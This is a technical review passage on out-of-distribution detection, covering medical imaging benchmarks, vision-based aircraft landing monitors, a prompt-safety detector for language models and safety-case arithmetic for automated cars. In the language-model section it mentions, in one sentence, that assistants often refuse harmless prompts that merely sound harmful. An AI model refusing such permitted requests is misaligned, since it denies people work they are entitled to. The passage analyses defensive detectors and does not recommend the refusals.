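Existing detectors often react to harmless changes. In one example from *ImageNet-OOD*, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the classifier's label but made the photograph rank much lower on two modern detection scores. The detectors in that study were generally more sensitive to covariate shift than to new classes.

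Training a network to detect new classes can also make it worse at recognising altered images of known ones, as Li and colleagues found with outlier exposure. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, explain this with a lower bound. Let L be the penalty that outlier exposure uses for outliers, averaged here over new classes. With K labels, its lowest possible value is log K. Then

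loss on altered images ≥ C − √2 · √(L − log K) − 2d

Here d measures how differently the available networks can behave on altered images and on new classes, and C is a constant that depends on the networks and the two kinds of data. As training pushes L down towards log K, the square root shrinks and the bound rises. If the network can't easily distinguish altered images from new classes, training it to make less confident predictions on new classes also makes its predictions on altered images less confident.

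The bound concerns the classifier's loss, which rises when the classifier becomes less confident, even if its labels stay correct. The bound therefore doesn't prove that accuracy must fall, but accuracy often fell in the experiments. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 networks, with noise as the covariate shift. All the methods except the MSP used additional images as outliers in training.

| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, noisy images | FPR95 |
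|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary training | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| POEM | 94.3% | 78.9% | 3.3% |
| Decoupled uncertainty learning | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |

Outlier exposure hardly changed accuracy on clean images but reduced it by almost 15 percentage points on noisy ones, so a developer who tested only clean images would not have noticed the loss. On a set of 200 ImageNet classes, the method reduced accuracy on noisy images by only 0.1 points, but it also improved detection much less, lowering FPR95 from 58.2% to 53.6%.

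Decoupled uncertainty learning, proposed by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, avoids the conflict on CIFAR-10 by separating two kinds of uncertainty. The network produces one positive number for each label. Their proportions give the label probabilities, and their total indicates the amount of evidence. For a cat-and-dog classifier, 90 and 10 give the same 90% probability of "cat" as 9 and 1, but indicate much more evidence. Training reduces the evidence for outliers while leaving their label probabilities nearly unchanged. The conflict is therefore not inevitable, but this method needs examples of outliers.

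Detectors can also struggle when the same change, such as fog, affects images of both known and new classes. *TrustLoRA* (2025) reports that models have trouble separating the two once images of the known classes have changed. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet and to several OOD datasets. Detectors that compared inputs with statistics of the clean training data fell to an AUROC of about 50%, no better than guessing. Yet the features of known and new classes were still easy to separate if the right direction in feature space was known.

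Their method estimates this direction during use. It divides each batch into inputs that look ID and inputs that look OOD, keeps a running average of each group's features, and scores new inputs by which average they are closer to. Its AUROC on the corrupted images was at least nine points higher than that of earlier methods. In the main tests, however, half of every batch was OOD. If OOD inputs are rare, the second group may consist mostly of unusual ID inputs, as happened with the self-updating detector that Balachandran tested.

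Developers can check for covariate shift with a separate detector that works on the image itself. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that a simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics detects such shifts almost perfectly. A hospital could use such a detector to warn technicians about a blurred scan while the classifier still labels it.

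## Evidence from medicine, aviation, driving and language models

Hospitals, aircraft makers and AI companies need to know how well a detector works on the inputs their own systems will receive. Few published tests come close to measuring this, and detectors tend to score best on the easiest outliers.

### Medical benchmarks

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 detectors on three medical tasks:

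- **Tissue slides.** The classifier tells dividing cells from lookalikes. The near-OOD images show other cancers, in humans and dogs.
- **Gallbladder surgery.** The classifier recognises instruments in video frames. The near-OOD images come from operations with different instruments.
- **Brain MRI.** The classifier separates people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. The near-OOD scans show strokes and tumours, or are CT scans, which look so different that nobody would expect the classifier to work on them.

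Most methods that do well on ordinary photographs did badly here. The table gives near-OOD AUROC, and the last column is the average over the three tasks. The ImageNet figures are from Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, except for ViM's, which Gutbrod and colleagues report.

| Method | ImageNet-1K | Medical images |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| MSP | 76.0% | 53.2% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 48.8% |
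| ViM | 72.1% | 80.7% |
| KNN | 71.1% | 71.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4% | 78.6% |

The MSP and energy scores performed close to chance. KNN, Mahalanobis and ViM, which combines features with the energy score, did better. Gutbrod and colleagues suspect, as Krumpl and colleagues do for industrial images, that less varied images and fewer classes give tidier features, but they leave this for others to test.

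The surgical classifier's confidence could be misleading. When it predicted "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images but 94% on robotic instruments from operations on pigs. Detection was poor even on far-OOD images. The MSP had an AUROC of 33% at separating gallbladder surgery from eye surgery and bowel polyps, and ViM reached only 55%. Some of this may be an artefact, because all the ID test frames came from a single operation that was not in the training data. If that operation looked unusual, every detector would perform worse.

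One method did far better than the rest, averaging 96.1%. It sums Mahalanobis distances from several network layers, using weights fitted to examples that include OOD images. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this result may be misleading. The method was nearly perfect on a tumour type photographed with a different scanner at a different institution, but much worse on one from the same scanner and institution as the training data. It seems to detect mainly changes in equipment, and detecting unfamiliar diseases on a hospital's own scanner is harder.

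OOD images are also far more common in *OpenMIBOOD* than in practice, as they are in the ImageNet test. According to its supplement, the surgical task has 427 ID test images, and that task's other datasets are on average 59 times larger. The brain task has only 181 ID scans, too few to reliably set a threshold for 1% false alarms.

### Two nearly perfect scores

*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the medical-AI company VUNO, reports an AUROC of 1.000 for two detectors that check whether an image is a standard colour photograph of the retina before a diagnostic system analyses it. One is a set of decision trees that uses 39 hand-designed measurements, and the other is a small neural network.

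The company trained both detectors on labelled examples of retinal photographs and other images, such as chest X-rays, brain scans and endoscopy images, so the task was ordinary classification with known classes. The paper describes its external test data as unseen, but two of the four sources, a collection of skin photographs and one of endoscopy images, also appear in its list of training sources.

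The trees relied mostly on the retina's round outline and the image's dark corners and smooth texture. These are sensible features for excluding a chest X-ray, but an image of a retina with an unfamiliar disease also has a round outline and dark corners, so the detector would presumably accept it.

The study's main conclusion is that the simple detector is up to six times faster than the network, at 31 milliseconds per image against 183 on an ordinary processor. Loading the model and the image took 173 of the network's 183 milliseconds. Without loading, the network took 10 milliseconds and the simple detector took 16. The simple detector might therefore be no faster on a hospital server that keeps the model in memory.

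The evidence is weaker still in *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (Gupta and Monga, 2026), which reports 99% accuracy for a detector that screens images before a brain tumour classifier labels them. The test used 50 brain MRI scans and 50 outliers, which were X-rays and non-medical images such as photographs. The detector caught all 50 outliers and wrongly rejected one MRI scan.

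By the rule of three, catching 50 out of 50 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 6%, even for outliers of exactly this kind. The task was also very easy, since the detector's first stage, which only checks whether an image has colour, was 97% accurate on its own.

The published false-alarm rates are also inconsistent. The paper reports 6% for the colour check alone and 2% for the two stages combined. The system rejects an image if either stage rejects it, so the combined rate can't be lower than the colour check's.

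Gupta and Monga call the benchmark preliminary and say it lacks harder cases, such as damaged MRI scans. The benchmark also contains no tumour types outside the classifier's list, which are more likely to cause a wrong diagnosis than non-medical photographs.

### How close the medical tests come to use

Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, chose outliers that resemble known failures in hospitals. Their detector checks the inputs to a model that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. Such a model can fail when the hospital's image archive sends it a scan of another body part, or when the patient has a different chest disease.

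The model usually outlined something tumour-like even on unsuitable scans, so the detector takes the model's features from around the outlined regions and passes them to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. The forest needs as few as 20 suitable and 20 unsuitable scans for training.

Across 2,232 scans, its AUROC was above 93% for other chest conditions, such as blood clots in the lung, and above 99% for scans of the abdomen. It was also above 94% for scans from patients with COVID-19 and with breast cancer, two kinds the team had kept out of training. This is the most encouraging of the medical results, but the team used scans from existing datasets to stand in for the hospital errors.

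*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* uses routine clinical scans and an already deployed model. The researchers searched six months of liver scans at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas and sampled 400 patients for validation and testing. This setting is closer to real use than any benchmark, but the study is retrospective. The researchers also first removed scans that were non-diagnostic or showed only part of the liver, which are among the inputs a detector might have to catch.

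No one seems to have published a prospective study of an OOD detector in routine clinical use, which would be planned in advance and follow new patients as they arrive. Such a study could use silent deployment, which *TRIAGE* describes, where the system processes live cases but clinicians don't see its output. A 2026 review of Alzheimer's models, *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, recommends such studies and notes that no comparable trials for that disease have been completed.

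Live testing matters because a classifier can perform worse in use than in development. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that its classifier's F1 score fell from 0.831 in development to 0.653 at a Vietnamese hospital. F1 combines the share of abnormal X-rays that the system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

Part of that drop may come from the F1 score itself, which depends on the proportion of abnormal images. About 48% of the training images were abnormal, compared with 28% at the hospital. A classifier that was right on 84% of normal and abnormal images alike would have an F1 of about 0.83 at the training proportion and 0.74 at the hospital's. One explanation in the study for the rest of the drop is that broken ribs and collarbones, which accounted for many of the missed cases, made up only 0.46% of training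 examples. A detector of new classes wouldn't have helped, since fractures were among the training labels.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after release. The paper recommends that developers run separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for falling performance, because either can happen without the other.

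### Landing an aircraft by camera

Aviation has much stricter targets. For large passenger aircraft, engineers aim for at most one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing by testing that an aircraft meets this target would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. The world's airlines make about 40 million flights a year, so if each lasted two hours, the test would take more than 37 years of all their flights.

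The European aviation regulator, EASA, has therefore proposed guidance for machine learning that does not rely on testing alone. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) write that EASA wants systems to monitor the model's input, output and internal representation of the situation during flight. The guidance also asks developers to define the model's operational design domain, which can include limits on weather, location and time of day.

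Dario and colleagues combined three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

1. The **domain monitor** uses the aircraft's position and attitude. It rejects an image if, for example, the aircraft is more than 3 nautical miles from the runway or banked by more than 10 degrees.
2. The **OOD monitor** measures an image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejects it if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
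3. The **model-scope monitor** checks whether the network's internal values fall within the ranges seen in correct detections.

They tested these on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, by a strict standard for how closely its box must match the runway. The middle columns give shares of all images, and the last column is calculated from the published rates.

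| Monitors | Correct but rejected | Wrong but accepted | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 15.9% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 15.0% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 6.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| Domain and model scope | 20.3% | 12.7% | 17.6% |
| All three | 31.1% | 10.5% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together cut accepted errors by about half, from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images. But the monitors rejected 41% of images, and rejecting the same number at random would have cut accepted errors to 12.0%. The system was still wrong on 17.7% of the images it accepted, and adding the OOD monitor to the other two did not lower this rate.

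This criticism is a little unfair for the domain monitor, which is meant to enforce the conditions that engineers have approved. An airline would not want to rely on the network outside those conditions, even if its output happened to be right. The criticism applies more to the OOD monitor, which is meant to reject images on which the network is more likely to fail.

The OOD monitor looked better on images with added blur, fog, noise or brightness. With medium blur, it caught every error by rejecting every image. With the mildest noise, it also caught every error, but it rejected 99.8% of images even though the network was right on 68% of them. With medium frosted blur, it missed most errors. Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for rare conditions, but conclude that their monitors reject too many images for safety-critical use.

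Valentin and colleagues built a monitor for the internal representation of a network that locates the four corners of a runway. They broke the network's features down into 512 recurring patterns, then trained a simple classifier to determine from the active patterns whether the network had found enough of a runway to justify a prediction. The classifier used only 34 of the patterns and had an AUROC of 96%.

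The negative examples were crops of the same images in which all four corners lay outside the frame. The monitor can therefore detect whether a runway is in view, but the test doesn't show whether it can detect when the network misplaces the corners of a visible runway. That error matters more once the aircraft is lined up. Valentin and colleagues estimate that an error of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's calculated position off by hundreds of metres. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels, but its mean was 4.4 because it did much worse on some difficult images.

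### Flagging unusual prompts

For language models, the most concerning OOD inputs are harmful requests. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) try to catch them without training on harmful examples. Their detector, T3, uses three existing text models to convert each prompt into lists of numbers. It then measures where the prompt lies relative to its nearest neighbours among about 40,000 safe prompts, and flags the prompt if those measurements are unusual.

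The table gives the share of safe prompts that one of T3's two versions flags when its threshold catches 95% of the harmful ones. This is a false-alarm rate, unlike FPR95, which is a miss rate.

| Harmful test set | Kind of text | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive posts | 2.0% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 3.5% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests and attacks | 45.4% |
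| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | Harmful requests | 68.0% |

Ganguly and colleagues compare these figures with those for specialised safety models, which often flagged far more safe prompts. On OffensEval, the model they call the best baseline flagged 75% of safe prompts. Standard OOD scores adapted from image research mostly flagged over 90%.

But the pattern in the table suggests that T3 detects differences in style as much as harm. The safe prompts are instructions to an assistant, and T3 does best on text that doesn't look like an instruction. Plainly worded requests for something dangerous use typical language, and T3 would have to reject about half of ordinary prompts to catch 95% of them.

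The same doubt applies to T3's results in other languages. It learned only from English prompts, yet its AUROC for toxic text was about 98% in all 14 languages of one test. Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that harm has a signature that doesn't depend on language. However, they describe the safe examples as coming from their own held-out collection, not from the languages being tested, so a detector that flagged everything in Japanese would also get an excellent score. Testing T3 on harmless Japanese prompts would show whether it does this.

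One test used safe prompts that sound harmful, which assistants often refuse by mistake. T3 flagged 25% of these in one version and 22% in the other, while LlamaGuard, a specialised safety model, flagged 15%.

T3 is fast enough for practical use. Checking a model's output every 20 tokens (word fragments) slowed generation by at most 6%. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. If 1 in 1,000 prompts were harmful, even the 2.0% false alarm rate measured on OffensEval would mean that fewer than 5% of alarms were correct.

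### Driving and the safety case

Before a carmaker can sell an automated car, it has to argue that the car is acceptably safe. Engineers present this argument and its evidence in a document called a safety case. The two works on driving discussed here use invented examples to explain the role of OOD detection in a safety case, and neither examines a real incident.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes a hypothetical car with a traffic-sign detector developed for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few examples of it. The detector may also have failed to learn another sign because of how the developers set up the training. Satellite positioning can show that the car has left Europe, but not that it is approaching a sign the detector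 never learned.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, work out how such warnings enter the numbers. In their example, a car has to recognise stop signs on public roads in Germany. The probability that it misses one without raising a warning must be at most 0.2%. The calculation needs four quantities:

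- p, the share of stop signs that the car misses when used within its scope
- d, the share of those misses that a monitor catches
- s, the share of uses outside the scope, for example in France or after a redesign of the sign
- r, the share of out-of-scope uses that the car detects

The probability of an unflagged miss is then at most

p(1 − s)(1 − d) + s(1 − r)

Kläs and colleagues' own formula differs negligibly. The second term assumes that the car misses every stop sign outside its scope unless it detects the problem. This assumption is pessimistic, but nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the scope.

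The table shows how high p can be as they add more evidence to the case.

| Evidence | Highest allowed p |
|---|---|
| Testing only, with no use outside the scope | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of uses are outside the scope | 0.15% |
| A monitor also catches 30% of misses within the scope | 0.21% |
| The car also detects 49.5% of out-of-scope uses | 0.25% |

Kläs and colleagues require 99.99% confidence that p is within its limit. To show that p is at most 0.20%, there must be fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 test images. The quality of the test data matters even more than detecting out-of-scope use. If 0.1% of the test labels could be wrong, the limit in the last row falls from 0.25% to 0.15%.

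The 49.5% is the detection rate that a safety case needs for out-of-scope use. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of all out-of-scope uses happen because the car has left Germany, and that a position check detects at least 99% of these. They give the car no credit for detecting the other half:

r = 0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.495

The zero means that nobody can justify a higher number, not that an OOD detector would miss everything else. Engineers can measure the 99% because they know what leaving Germany involves and can test the position check at the border as often as they like. To measure a rate for all remaining cases, they would need a representative sample, which requires knowing what those cases are and how often each occurs. Data from inside the scope can determine only the false-alarm rate, and tests on chosen outliers can only compare detectors. Estimates of how often unseen situations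 occur may help estimate s, but not r.

Using a benchmark result instead can lead engineers to approve a car that exceeds its target. Suppose a detector catches 90% of OOD images on a benchmark, and the engineers apply that figure to the second half. They get r = 0.945, which raises the allowed p to 0.28%. If the detector catches only 20% of the cases that occur in use, a car at that limit has a 0.22% probability of an unflagged miss.

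Kläs and colleagues leave OOD detectors out of the calculation but still recommend them as a last line of defence that may catch some of what the designers overlooked. The landing system's domain monitor is easier to include because it applies fixed rules to measured positions and angles, which engineers can verify.

The share of cases with a justified detection rate can grow as engineers learn more. Suppose they find from cars in use that redesigned signs account for 20% of out-of-scope uses. They can then photograph the new signs and test the detector on them. If it catches at least 80%, r rises from 0.495 to 0.655, with the detection rate for the remaining 30% of cases still counted as zero.
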